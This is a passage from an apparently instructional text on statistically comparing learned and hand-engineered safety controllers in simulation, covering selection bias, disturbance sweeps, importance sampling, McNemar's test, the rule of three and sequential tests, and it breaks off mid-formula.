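Teams often train several controllers and keep the best. Suppose a team trains ten, with the values of T and I from the earlier example, and picks the one with the fewest violations in 500 shared scenarios. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, the winner will on average appear 6.3 points safer than the method's average. About 6.0 of those points are real, because 500 shared scenarios are enough to rank the controllers fairly accurately. With 20 scenarios, the winner would appear 9.2 points safer, but only 4.1 of those points would be real.

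A manufacturer has good reason to use the best of ten trained controllers, but that controller's violation rate should not be presented as typical of the training method. Training ten and keeping the best is also a method, but the experiment has run it only once, so testing its reliability requires several batches of ten. As with tuning, the hand-engineered baseline should get a comparable search.

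Henderson and colleagues criticised published results that showed only the top few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that scoring by the maximum changed the ranking of two methods, CURL and DER. CURL's published result used this kind of scoring and appeared better than the result for DER, an older method. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published result.

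### Fresh seeds, opened once

Tuning on the test scenarios has a similar effect, which Patterson and colleagues call *maximisation bias*. The best of many noisy estimates tends to be too good, and the bias grows with the number of settings tried. If an engineer tests 100 equally safe sets of gains on 500 scenarios, and the interaction effect is 20 points, the best-scoring set will appear about 2.2 points safer than it is.

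The error can be much larger for a network. If the team trains one network for each of 100 equally good settings, the best network will appear about 10 points safer than the average, mostly because of a lucky training seed. Most of that lead would remain on fresh evaluation seeds, because this particular network really is safer, but on average all of it would disappear if the team retrained with the same settings. A team that wants to use that network therefore needs only fresh evaluation seeds to test it, while a team that recommends the settings also needs fresh training seeds.

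Patterson and colleagues describe a common two-stage procedure. The researcher chooses the settings with one group of seeds, then reports results from a new and usually larger group. This gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen settings' performance. But the first stage may have missed the best settings, and even a narrow interval from the second stage leaves out that uncertainty. Repeating both stages several times accounts for it but takes considerable computation.

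The fresh scenarios give a fair test only if nobody uses their results to change a controller. A team that sees the results, widens a safety margin and runs the test again has tuned on the test. Reveron-Fonseca made it hard to do this by accident. Learning rates were chosen using three training seeds that were not used in any evaluation. The final test used 64 new maps, and the software recorded a fingerprint of the planned analysis before opening them. After that, it would not reopen them for a different analysis.

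The first experiment compared a network with memory to one without. The network with memory led by 25 points and was ahead on 29 of 30 training seeds. For the final test, Reveron-Fonseca enlarged the memory-free network and added the time elapsed in each episode to its inputs. On the new maps, it came within 3.3 points of the network with memory. Most of the original lead had come from knowing the elapsed time, which both networks could have been given from the start. Running more training seeds could not have identified this cause, although 30 were plenty to show that the lead was real.

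Reveron-Fonseca later tested two more versions on the same maps. These networks had not been trained on the maps, but Reveron-Fonseca designed the extra tests after seeing the other versions' scores on those maps, and the study labels the new results exploratory.

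## Choosing the disturbances: samples, sweeps and searches

A seed determines which scenarios are drawn, but the experimenter must first decide how strong the simulated gusts can be and how often strong ones occur. Experimenters commonly build a disturbance set in one of three ways, each suited to a different question.

A *random sample* draws scenarios from a distribution meant to match the conditions of use, so it estimates the probability of a violation under those conditions. A *sweep* steps through chosen levels of a disturbance, such as gusts of 2, 4 and 6 metres per second, usually with the same number of runs at each. It shows how the failure rate changes with severity, but it doesn't give an overall failure rate, because the number of runs at each level doesn't reflect how often that level occurs in use.

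A *search* uses the results of earlier runs to look for scenarios where the controller fails. For example, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searched simulated aircraft encounters for the most likely path to a near collision. A successful search proves that a failure exists and gives the designer an example to study. It doesn't measure how often such failures occur, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are none.

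Scenarios from a search are also a poor basis for ranking controllers. Suppose a learned controller and a hand-engineered one each fail in 1% of scenarios, and their failures are unrelated. A team searches until it has found 100 scenarios in which the learned controller fails, then replays them with the hand-engineered one. The hand-engineered controller fails in about one of them, so it appears 100 times safer, although the two are equally safe.

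### How the weights decide the ranking

To get an overall failure rate from a sweep, someone has to weight its levels. If f_j is a controller's failure rate at level j and w_j is the share of runs in use at that level, the overall rate is the sum of w_j f_j. The weights can reverse a ranking, as with the calm and gusty scenarios earlier. In this invented example, a rare level decides the ranking.

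| Gusts | Learned controller fails | Hand-engineered controller fails | Share of runs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1% | 0.5% | 90% |
| Moderate | 1% | 3% | 9.5% |
| Severe | 30% | 10% | 0.5% |
| **All, equal weights** | **10.4%** | **4.5%** | |
| **All, weighted by use** | **0.34%** | **0.79%** | |

The learned controller fails more than twice as often as the hand-engineered one with equal weights, but less than half as often with the weights from use. If mild and moderate gusts stay in the same proportion to each other, the ranking changes when severe gusts make up about 2.7% of runs. An operator who knows only that the share is below 1% can therefore choose the learned controller. An operator who thinks it is between 1% and 5% needs better weather data rather than more simulation.

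Nearly half of the learned controller's failures in use would happen in severe gusts, so an operator who keeps the drone on the ground then would cut its failure rate from 0.34% to 0.19%. The same rule would barely help the hand-engineered controller. A random sample of 1,000 runs would contain only about five severe gusts, too few to reveal this difference. If a study publishes the failure rate at every gust level, readers can weight the rates to match their own conditions.

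### Sixty ways to push a legged robot

In October 2026, Banuş and colleagues published a sweep of pushes on a simulated Unitree Go2, a 15-kilogram four-legged robot, walking on flat ground. Each run included one push, which instantly changed the velocity of the robot's body. The pushes were in six directions (forward, backward, left, right, up and down) at ten strengths from 0.5 to 5 metres per second. They ran each controller 100 times in each of the 60 combinations of direction and strength. The robot survived a run if its body didn't touch the ground or tip too far in the 5.5 seconds after the push.

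The hand-engineered controller uses a physical model to plan the forces on the feet. In the learned controller, a network plans these forces and also adjusts the body's motion and height, the footholds and the pace of the gait. Hand-written layers then turn the network's outputs into joint commands.

Averaged over the 60 conditions, the learned controller survived 77.29% of runs, with a standard deviation of 1.15 points over three training seeds. The model-based controller survived 50.35%. A second learned controller, which commands the joints directly, survived 54.01% and varied more between seeds. Even with only three seeds, the 95% interval for the first learned controller's average is about 3 points either side, so luck in training can't explain its 27-point lead over the model-based controller.

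The average gives every condition the same weight, although real robots are pushed upwards at 5 metres per second less often than they are nudged sideways at 0.5. Banuş and colleagues therefore treat it as a secondary result. The learned controller survived every run with pushes of up to 2 metres per second, so it would have scored 100% in a sweep that stopped there. Its average on the 36 stronger conditions was about 62%.

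A better summary is the push strength at which half the runs fail. For pushes to the left, this was 2.26 metres per second for the model-based controller and 4.19 for the learned one. For pushes to the right, it was 1.96 and 3.80. No weighting of the pushes up to 2 metres per second could reverse the ranking, because the learned controller never fell at those strengths, while the model-based one fell in just over half its runs when pushed to the right at 2 metres per second. The threshold also varies less between training seeds than survival at a single push strength does. For leftward pushes of 4 metres per second, where the survival curve is steep, survival had a standard deviation of 14.7 points between seeds, but the three seeds' thresholds all lay between 3.95 and 4.26 metres per second.

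The team also retrained the controller five times, each time disabling one of the network's abilities. Without foothold control, average survival fell from 77.4% to 66.6%. The threshold dropped by 1.19 metres per second for leftward pushes but rose by 0.31 for downward ones. The team takes this as evidence that foothold control helps in some directions and hurts in others. The leftward drop is convincing, but the downward gain is no larger than the spread between seeds in the leftward threshold, and each disabled version was trained only once. The same caution applies to the other four abilities, whose removal lowered average survival by 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points.

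Banuş and colleagues limit their claim to these controllers as configured. The learned controller had trained on pushes from the same six directions, and the team says a joint-commanding controller could also be optimised for this test. A robot that survived a push may not have resumed its commanded walk. The team did not test on hardware, on uneven ground or with pushes that twist the body.

### One disturbance at a time, or several at once

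The pushes varied in direction and strength, but most machines face several kinds of disturbance. The simplest sweep varies one kind and keeps the rest at their normal values. In 2021, Yuan and colleagues ran two such sweeps in safe-control-gym, which stores a test's settings in a configuration file that other teams can load. They tested five controllers that balanced a pole on a cart, first varying the length of the pole and then the amount of random noise added to the controllers' commands.

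The two controllers with a physical model coped better with an unexpected pole length than those trained by reinforcement learning without one. The team reports no such advantage under command noise. One reinforcement learner had trained against an adversary that disturbed its commands. It held up well under command noise but was weaker when the pole's length changed, so a reader who saw only the noise test would have overestimated its robustness.

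It helps to use the same scenarios at every level of a sweep as well as for every controller. *Output-Feedback Integral Sliding-Mode Extremum Seeking with Super-Twisting Differentiation* (2026), which compares methods for steering a system to its best operating point, froze all gains and then ran every method on the same 100 new scenarios at five disturbance strengths. One method's success rate fell to 57% at the strongest level. Because the scenarios were the same at every level, harder starting conditions can't explain the drop.

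*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) uses the one-at-a-time design for vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each disturbed run has one disturbance at one of three severities and uses the same task and seed as the undisturbed run, so researchers can trace a change in the result to that disturbance.

Testing combinations of disturbances requires more conditions. With five disturbances at five levels each, including the normal one, a one-at-a-time sweep has 21 conditions, while a full *grid* of every combination has 3,125. A *space-filling* design spreads a smaller number of conditions over the whole range. A common version is the Latin hypercube. For 100 conditions, the experimenter divides the range of each disturbance into 100 slices and uses every slice once, in an order shuffled separately for each disturbance. Each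 disturbance then takes 100 values instead of five. Most combinations remain untested, though, so the design can miss a small region where a controller fails.

A one-at-a-time sweep can miss failures that need two causes. Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026), in *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate*, simulated a controller for a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnets. The controller combines a learned model of the plasma with an optimiser that sets the coil voltages. When the team lowered the voltage limit from 500 to 200 volts, the controller still met its targets, but only narrowly. When measurements arrived 1 millisecond late, it met them comfortably. With both faults it lost control of the plasma. (One label in the results gives the delay in the combined case as 3 milliseconds.)

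These runs belong to a set of 24 cases. Kumar and colleagues report full or marginal success in 83% of them, but their tables list five failures, which would make the rate 79%. They chose the cases to cover a range of conditions rather than to match how often each occurs, so neither rate is an estimate of how reliable the controller would be in a power plant. They ask readers to treat the outcomes as a map of where the controller works.

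In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) measured, run by run, the effect of combining disturbances. Six vision-language-action models performed tabletop tasks with a simulated robot arm from 400 fixed set-ups. In each set-up, the researchers disturbed the camera position, the lighting, the arm's starting pose, the image quality, the motors' response and the wording of the instruction, first one at a time and then all together at the same strengths.

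At medium severity, the model VLA-JEPA passed all six separate tests in more set-ups than it passed the combined test. The gap was 11 percentage points (95% interval 2.75 to 19.5), and it persisted when the team repeated the runs with new random numbers. Combining the disturbances therefore caused extra failures. Chance alone would tend to produce the opposite result, because a model has to succeed six times to pass the separate tests and only once to pass the combined one.

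Overall pass rates can hide the effects of combining disturbances. For OpenVLA-OFT at medium severity, 13.5% of the set-ups failed only when disturbances were combined, while 13.75% passed the combined test despite failing at least one separate test. These nearly cancelled out, so the share of set-ups that passed every separate test and the share that passed the combined test differed by only 0.25 percentage points.

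The study's most striking figure is weaker evidence because it comes from VLA-JEPA, a model whose actions are partly random. At mild severity, 75% of VLA-JEPA's failures under combined disturbances came from set-ups in which it had passed every separate test. A model that failed 5% of runs by chance, whatever the disturbance, would pass six tests in a row 74% of the time, so it would produce almost the same figure even if combining disturbances had no effect.

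*VLA-GAUGE* (2026) recommends testing disturbances one at a time to find a model's sensitivities and choose suitable intensities, and also testing them in combination. A practical plan for comparing safety controllers is to sweep each disturbance separately, then use a space-filling design over those that affected the results.

### Stronger disturbances and different ones

A controller's *design range* is the set of disturbances it was tuned or trained for. Tests within this range show whether the controller does what its designer intended, and going beyond it shows how quickly performance degrades. The legged robot's network was trained on pushes of up to 3 metres per second, so 24 of the 60 test conditions were stronger than any in its training. Its thresholds for sideways pushes were above 3 metres per second, so its performance didn't collapse at the edge of its training range.

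A mathematical proof of safety applies only within its stated range. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) tested a neural network that drives a simulated car up a hill. Other researchers had proved that the network would reach a required score from every starting position in a given interval if the car started at rest. When the car started with a small random speed instead, the network missed that score in about 16 runs per million.

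The range can be hard to define when several quantities change together, and checking each disturbance against its own limits isn't enough. In one of the tokamak tests, a combined disturbance took the plasma outside the conditions on which the learned model had trained, and the model's errors grew. Yet one of the two quantities, the internal inductance (a measure of how concentrated the current is), would have risen only to about 0.85, which is within the 0.5 to 0.9 covered by the training data.

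A disturbance can also differ in structure from those a controller was designed for, even if it is no larger. *Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested three vision-language-action models that steer a robot to follow a person through simulated buildings. A "current" pushed the robot steadily in one direction, a "gust" pushed it at random with an average of zero, and a "veer" turned it slightly to one side whenever it moved forward, as a worn wheel might. In each episode, all three models faced the same seeded disturbance. The table gives the share of its undisturbed success that each model lost at the highest severity.

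| Model | Success without disturbance | Lost to current | Lost to veer | Lost to gust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 61.6% | 66% | 54% | 36% |
| LightNav-0 | 91.5% | 47% | 7% | 19% |
| OmTrackVLA | 78.0% | 59% | 80% | 33% |

Steady currents did more damage than gusts of the same strength, probably because random pushes partly cancel out. A controller that passes a test with strong gusts may therefore fail in a steady wind of the same strength.

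The type of disturbance also affects the ranking. By these figures, OmTrackVLA succeeded in about 32% of episodes with a current, compared with 21% for Uni-NaVid. With a veer, OmTrackVLA succeeded in 16% and Uni-NaVid in 28%. Unequal exposure may explain part of this reversal, since the veer acts only during forward steps, which make up 96% of OmTrackVLA's steps and 57% of Uni-NaVid's. Exposure can't fully explain it, because LightNav-0 moved forward in 80% of its steps and its success rate fell very little. Zlotnikov and colleagues report these shares of forward steps, as any study should if a controller's behaviour affects how much disturbance it receives.

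Timing is another part of structure. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the model LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the place where it had to put an object changed before the run began, and in 29.2% when it changed during the run. But when the camera changed, the model succeeded in 6.3% of runs if the change came before the run and 60.8% if it came during. Testing only one timing would have given the wrong impression of how the model performs under the other.

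### Testing rare failures more often

If a controller fails once in 100,000 runs, a random sample needs millions of runs to measure the rate well. *Importance sampling* reduces this number by drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in use and q(x) its probability in the test. Let F_c(x) be 1 if controller c fails in scenario x and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated failure rate from n test scenarios drawn from q is

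p̂_c = (1/n) Σ F_c(x_i) P(x_i) / q(x_i).

If the test includes a scenario ten times as often as it occurs in use, each failure in it counts for a tenth. The estimate is unbiased as long as q gives some probability to every scenario in which the controller can fail. Its variance, as Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, set out, depends heavily on q. Here it is

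(1/n) [ Σ F_c(x)² P(x)² / q(x) − p_c² ],

where the sum runs over all scenarios. A scenario adds a lot to the variance if the controller fails in it and the test seldom includes it.

The best choice of q is proportional to F_c(x)P(x), which puts every test in a scenario where the controller fails. Nobody can use it directly, because it requires knowing the failure rate in advance, as *Transfer Importance Sampling* (2022) points out. Practical methods approximate it, and according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) they need many examples of failures to learn from. Those failures come from a particular controller, so a scheme that suits one controller may work badly for another.

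Suppose strong gusts and slippery patches each occur in one run in 1,000. The learned controller fails only in strong gusts and the hand-engineered one only on slippery patches, each in half of those runs, so both have a failure rate of 0.05%. A team has studied only the learned controller's failures, so it gives 90% of its 1,000 tests to strong gusts and draws the rest from normal conditions.

| | Learned | Hand-engineered |
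|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Expected failures in 1,000 tests | 450 | 0.05 |
| Amount each failure adds to the estimate | 0.0001 points | 1 point |
| Estimated failure rate | 0.05%, with a standard error of 0.002 points | Zero in 95% of experiments, 1% or more in the rest |

The estimates for both controllers are unbiased. Over many repetitions of the experiment, those for the hand-engineered controller average 0.05%, its true failure rate. But a single experiment will usually find no failures of that controller, giving an estimate of zero, and in about one experiment in 20 the estimate will be at least 20 times the true rate. Measuring that rate to a given precision this way would take ten times as many runs as ordinary random sampling.

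Feng and colleagues describe the same problem for automated cars. Testers often use a stand-in model of a car to choose dangerous scenarios, because they don't have the software of the car they will test. The resulting set misses some scenarios that are dangerous for the real car and includes others that it handles easily. Feng and colleagues updated the set after each test of the real car. They report that this reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 in a simulated study of cars cutting in. But the updated set is tailored to that car, so using it to compare the car with a rival would bring the problem back.

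For a comparison, the test should cover the known failures of every controller. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes using a mixture of distributions to cover each region of dangerous scenarios, and the same approach works with two controllers. If the team in the example gave 45% of its tests to strong gusts, 45% to slippery patches and 10% to normal conditions, each controller's estimated failure rate would have a standard error of about 6% of the true rate. The team could still run both controllers on the same scenarios, multiplying each paired difference by P(x)/q(x). The test could still miss a kind of failure that nobody knows about, because only the tests in normal conditions could reveal it.

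The team could instead build a separate scheme for each controller. *Neural Bridge Sampling* did this for two learned controllers in a simulated car race. Their average scores were almost the same, 903 and 899, but the first scored disastrously in about 25 races per million and the second in about 9.5. They also failed on different kinds of track. Separate schemes give up the benefit of shared scenarios, but that benefit is small when failures are this rare and different, because the two controllers would seldom fail in the same scenario.

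## Reading the counts: a worked comparison with 500 shared runs

In the balancing-board test, the learned controller violated safety in 36 of 500 scenarios and the robust one in 9. How much we can conclude from those counts depends on where the scenarios came from and how often both controllers failed in the same ones. Harwani and colleagues published enough detail to follow the comparison from design to conclusion.

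### Five hundred simulated boards

Each of the 500 shared scenarios combines a simulated board with its own noise sequence. The boards are drawn from the models that the team fitted to hardware measurements, and they differ in the torque needed to break the tyre's grip, how far a successful pulse turns them, and how they respond to the sliding weight. The speed per unit of weight shift varies by up to 20% around a measured value, and the delay in reaching that speed varies by up to 30% around an assumed 0.8 seconds.

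The nominal controller ignores static friction and makes the strength of each pulse proportional to the heading error. Its goal is to bring the board within 10° of the target heading, but when the error is below 26°, the pulse is too weak to overcome the average static friction. A board that ends up 14° off therefore gets pulses of about half the torque needed to turn it, and does not move.

"Learned" here means that the controller acts on the mean of the fitted models. It sends a full-strength pulse if the predicted reduction in heading error is more than 1°, and it brakes according to the mean stopping distance. The robust controller adds designed margins and updates its friction estimate during the run. Neither is a trained neural policy, so the results are not evidence about such policies.

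The robust controller plans for the longest stopping distance within the 20% and 30% ranges. The test draws from these same ranges, so the controller's assumptions about how wrong the mean can be are accurate. Harwani and colleagues say that the test shows whether a controller handles the uncertainty it was designed for, not whether the models are correct.

The comparison used the same 500 boards on talc-treated wood and on a stickier floor, where breaking the tyre's grip takes more torque on average than the flywheel can supply.

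| | Nominal | Learned | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Talc-treated wood** | | | |
| Completed without violation | 1.8% | 84.0% | 92.6% |
| Violation | 20.4% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Entered the person's circle | 6.0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Left the arena | 14.8% | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| Ran out of time | 77.8% | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Stopped deliberately | 0% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Median time of safe missions (seconds) | 210 | 125 | 125 |
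| Smallest clearance, 5th percentile (metres) | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| **High-friction floor** | | | |
| Completed without violation | 0% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Violation | 6.8% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Ran out of time | 93.2% | 96.6% | 5.0% |
| Stopped deliberately | 0% | 0% | 94.6% |

On talc, the robust controller's caution did not increase its median mission time, and it finished more missions than the learned controller. On the sticky floor, it had no violations but completed only two of 500 missions. It usually detected within about half a minute that it could not turn, and aborted the mission. That is the right decision on such a floor, but it means these runs provide little evidence of how safely the controller drives there.

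### Which changes made the difference

The team added the robust controller's extra parts to the learned controller one at a time on talc-treated wood to find out what they contributed. Adding only planning for the longest stopping distance cut violations from 7.2% to 2.2% and raised completion to 91.4%. That is 25 fewer violations, out of a difference of 27 between the learned and robust controllers. The remaining parts might have prevented many of the same violations if added first, so the 25 don't measure how much credit each part deserves.

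The friction update did not improve completion on this floor. Adding only the update and the option to stop changed the learned controller's completion rate from 84.0% to 83.0%. A version with the friction estimate frozen completed 93.8% of missions, slightly more than the full robust controller. These gaps are only five or six runs and could be due to chance. The update helped on the sticky floor, where it led the controller to stop.

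The controllers check the whole braking path for obstacles. Checking only the stopping point instead made almost no difference, changing one run for the learned controller and none for the robust one. The route planner already kept the straight stretches clear of the person, so this test can't show whether the fuller check would matter elsewhere.

Two intermediate baselines each correct one of the nominal controller's errors. The aggressive variant described earlier, with full-strength pulses and naive braking, finished 28.6% of missions and violated safety in 67.2%. Its better steering gets the board moving, but it brakes too late. The other baseline used the learned stopping distance but kept the weak pulses, which leave the board stuck, and it finished 5.4% of missions.

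The team also proved that, under the assumed heading drift, the chance that the board strays sideways past its margin at any given point of a braking path is at most 4.6% per braking. Over a mission with three stops, this limit adds up to nearly 14%, far above the 1.8% of runs that ended in a violation. Straying past the margin does harm only if there is something just beyond it, and the proof doesn't cover failed turns, so the team relies on the simulated counts for the overall rate.

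### An interval for each rate

A violation rate from 500 runs is an estimate. The textbook 95% interval around an observed share p̂ is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

but it works badly near zero. If a controller has no violations, the interval has no width, as if 500 runs had proved that the controller never fails. Harwani and colleagues use the *Wilson interval*, which contains every probability p that satisfies

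|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error now comes from the candidate probability p instead of the observed share, so it isn't zero when the count is zero. For the robust controller's 9 violations, the interval runs from 0.9% to 3.4%. The same formula gives 5.2% to 9.8% for the learned controller and 17.1% to 24.2% for the nominal one.

These intervals don't overlap, but requiring that of every comparison would be too strict. If the learned controller had violated safety in 24 runs instead of 36, its interval would start at 3.2% and overlap the robust controller's. Yet a direct test of the difference would give a p-value of about 0.015, even if the two controllers had never failed in the same scenario. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for ranking robot controllers, also notes that comparing intervals tends to detect fewer real differences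 than testing for a difference directly.

### McNemar's test

The usual direct test for yes-or-no outcomes in shared scenarios is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the *discordant pairs*, the scenarios in which one controller violates safety and the other does not. Let b be the number in which only the learned controller fails and c the number in which only the robust one does. If the two are equally safe, either controller is equally likely to be the one that fails in each discordant pair. Then b follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability one half, as the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives.

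The exact p-value is the chance that fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c did. With many discordant pairs, researchers often use an approximation with a continuity correction:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

which they compare with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. In *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot policies on paired seeds, the researchers use the exact version below 25 discordant pairs and the approximation from 25 upwards.

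The totals of 36 and 9 give b − c = 27, but they don't determine b or c, because both controllers may have failed in some of the same scenarios. If they both failed in x scenarios, then b = 36 − x and c = 9 − x. Harwani and colleagues report a p-value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for violations. With the continuity correction, x = 5 gives this value, while x = 4 gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ and x = 6 gives 6.0 × 10⁻⁶. No value of x reproduces the published figure under the exact test or the uncorrected approximation. The table below is therefore a reconstruction from the totals and the p-value.

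| | Robust: no violation | Robust: violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learned: no violation** | 460 | 4 | 464 |
| **Learned: violation** | 31 | 5 | 36 |
| **Total** | 491 | 9 | 500 |

The corrected statistic is 26²/35, or about 19.3. Among these simulated boards, luck in the draw of scenarios is a very poor explanation for the robust controller's lower violation rate. This conclusion doesn't depend on the reconstruction, because the corrected p-value would be about 0.0001 if the failures never overlapped and below 0.000001 if they overlapped as much as possible.

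The choice of test version matters more when there are few discordant pairs. On talc-treated wood, the learned controller entered the person's circle in 4 runs and the robust controller in none, so all 4 runs are discordant and nothing needs to be reconstructed.

| Version of McNemar's test | p-value for 4 against 0 |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.125 |
| Approximation with correction | 0.134 |
| Approximation without correction | 0.046 |
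| Mid-p | 0.063 |

The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour it as a compromise between exact tests, which are too cautious, and approximations, which often raise more false alarms than they should. *NeutronGym* (2026), a test of language-model agents that design scientific instruments, uses the exact version throughout because the approximation is unreliable with few discordant pairs. Either choice is defensible if the experimenter makes it before seeing the results. Here, only the uncorrected approximation gives a p-value below the usual 0.05, so the evidence that the robust controller is better at avoiding the person is weak, and most of its demonstrated advantage is in staying inside the arena.

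The exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant pairs, and with exactly six, all must be in the same direction. *NeutronGym* reports the discordant counts with its p-values so that readers can see how few runs a result may depend on.

The test also requires the pairs to be independent. The board experiment meets this condition within the simulation because each scenario uses a newly drawn board. If the team had run ten noise sequences on each of 50 boards, one awkward board could have produced ten discordant pairs. As *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) explains for agents tested repeatedly on the same task, (b − c)/n would still be the correct observed difference, but the exact test would no longer control the rate of false alarms.

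### How much the shared scenarios saved

The difference in violation rates is (b − c)/n, or 5.4 percentage points, with an estimated variance of

[ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n.

With the reconstructed counts, the standard error is 1.16 points, and the 95% interval for the difference is 3.1 to 7.7 points. If each controller had run on its own 500 scenarios, the standard error would have been 1.30 points and the interval 2.9 to 7.9. Sharing scenarios cut the variance by about a fifth, as much as adding 130 scenarios per controller would have.

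This reduction in variance is small compared with the tenfold reduction possible for two clearances with a correlation of 0.9. The correlation between the two controllers' violations is only about 0.25, and with these totals it could not have been higher than 0.49. Even if the learned controller had also failed in all 9 scenarios where the robust one failed, 27 discordant pairs would have remained, and the variance would have been about 40% lower than with separate scenarios.

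For rare violations, the greatest possible saving is roughly

2p_R / (p_L + p_R),

where p_R is the lower of the two rates. The safer the better controller, the fewer failures it has to share with the other. Clearance has no such limit. One controller can stay 15 centimetres further from the person in every scenario, and the two sets of clearances will still be perfectly correlated. Clearance also gives information in all 500 runs, while McNemar's test makes no use of the 460 in which both controllers were safe.

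### What zero violations show

None of the 500 robust runs on talc entered the person's circle, but the probability of entry could still be above zero. If that probability is p, the chance of seeing no entries in 500 runs is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which is about 5% at p = 0.6% and lower for any higher p. This result therefore limits the probability of entry to at most about 0.6%, with 95% confidence.

The general version is the *rule of three*. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. For smaller samples, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives limits for robots of 13.9% after 20 trials without a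 failure and 5.8% after 50. According to Badithela and colleagues, robot studies typically run 20 to 30 hardware trials per controller. A controller that passes every trial in such a test could still have a failure rate of around one in ten.

The rule of three is easy to misuse in a comparison. The learned controller entered the circle in 0.8% of runs. That figure is a best estimate, so it should not be compared with the robust controller's 0.6%, which is a pessimistic limit. The comparable figure for the learned controller is its 95% upper limit, about 1.8%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule because decision makers who compare interventions may mix methods in this way. If neither controller has any violations, both get the same limit, and there are no discordant pairs to show which is safer.

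### Rarer harms need more runs

To show with 95% confidence that a violation rate is below a target p, an experimenter needs about 3/p runs if none of them has a violation. Each violation increases the number of runs needed. The table gives approximate numbers for the same confidence level.

| Rate to rule out | No violations | One violation | Two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
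| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

Showing that one controller is safer than another can take many more than 500 runs. Suppose the hand-engineered controller violates safety once in 1,000 runs and the learned one half as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, you would need about 47,000 separate scenarios for each controller. Running both controllers on the same scenarios reduces the number to about 16,000 at best, if the learned controller fails only where the hand-engineered one does.

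A simulator can run 47,000 short scenarios, but collecting the equivalent with a vehicle on a road is difficult. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the classic calculation for self-driving cars. Drivers in the United States have roughly one fatality per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatality to show that its rate is no higher. The paper concludes that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. The test fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

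How much testing is enough depends on which harm the tester counts. In a mailing-list post, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) read from Kalra and Paddock's graph that about a million miles would be enough for crashes. A hundred cars could drive that in a year at 10,000 miles each. He argued that seat belts and air bags would still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. This assumes that the self-driving car's crashes are no more severe than a human driver's, which a count of crashes doesn't test.

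A later post on the same list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat the car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. Developers would take many precautions in building such a car, so they start with some confidence in it. The post's author and colleagues calculated how much safe driving adds to that confidence, and still found strong claims hard to prove. Much of the final confidence depends on the initial confidence, which has to come from other evidence.

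### Stopping early

All of these calculations assume that the experimenter fixed the number of runs in advance. Checking the p-value as results come in, and stopping once it drops below 0.05, makes a false alarm more likely because each check is another chance for one. With five evenly spaced checks of an ordinary test, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% instead of 5%, and with ten it is about 19%. *Physical AI* points out that the rule of three doesn't allow for this kind of stopping either.

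In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem by repeatedly applying a standard test, designed for a fixed number of trials, as simulated results arrived. The test's false-alarm rate rose above the permitted 5%. Adding trials after an inconclusive result and running the test again also raises the false-alarm rate.

Their alternative, STEP, is a *sequential test*, which lets the experimenter check the results after every trial. The experimenter chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable chance of error, and STEP divides that chance among the trials to work out in advance which results justify stopping at each point. In a towel-folding task with success rates of 56% and 92%, it reached a decision after about 20 trials per policy, although the team had run 50. When two policies placed a carrot on a plate in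 68% and 76% of attempts, it had not reached a decision after 100 trials each. If those were the true rates, a reliable decision would have required setting the maximum at about 500.

STEP handles only yes-or-no results and models the two policies' outcomes as independent, so it gains nothing from shared scenarios. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a sequential test called N-SCORE for any score between 0 and 1. It starts with an evidence value of 1 and, after each trial, multiplies it by

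1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

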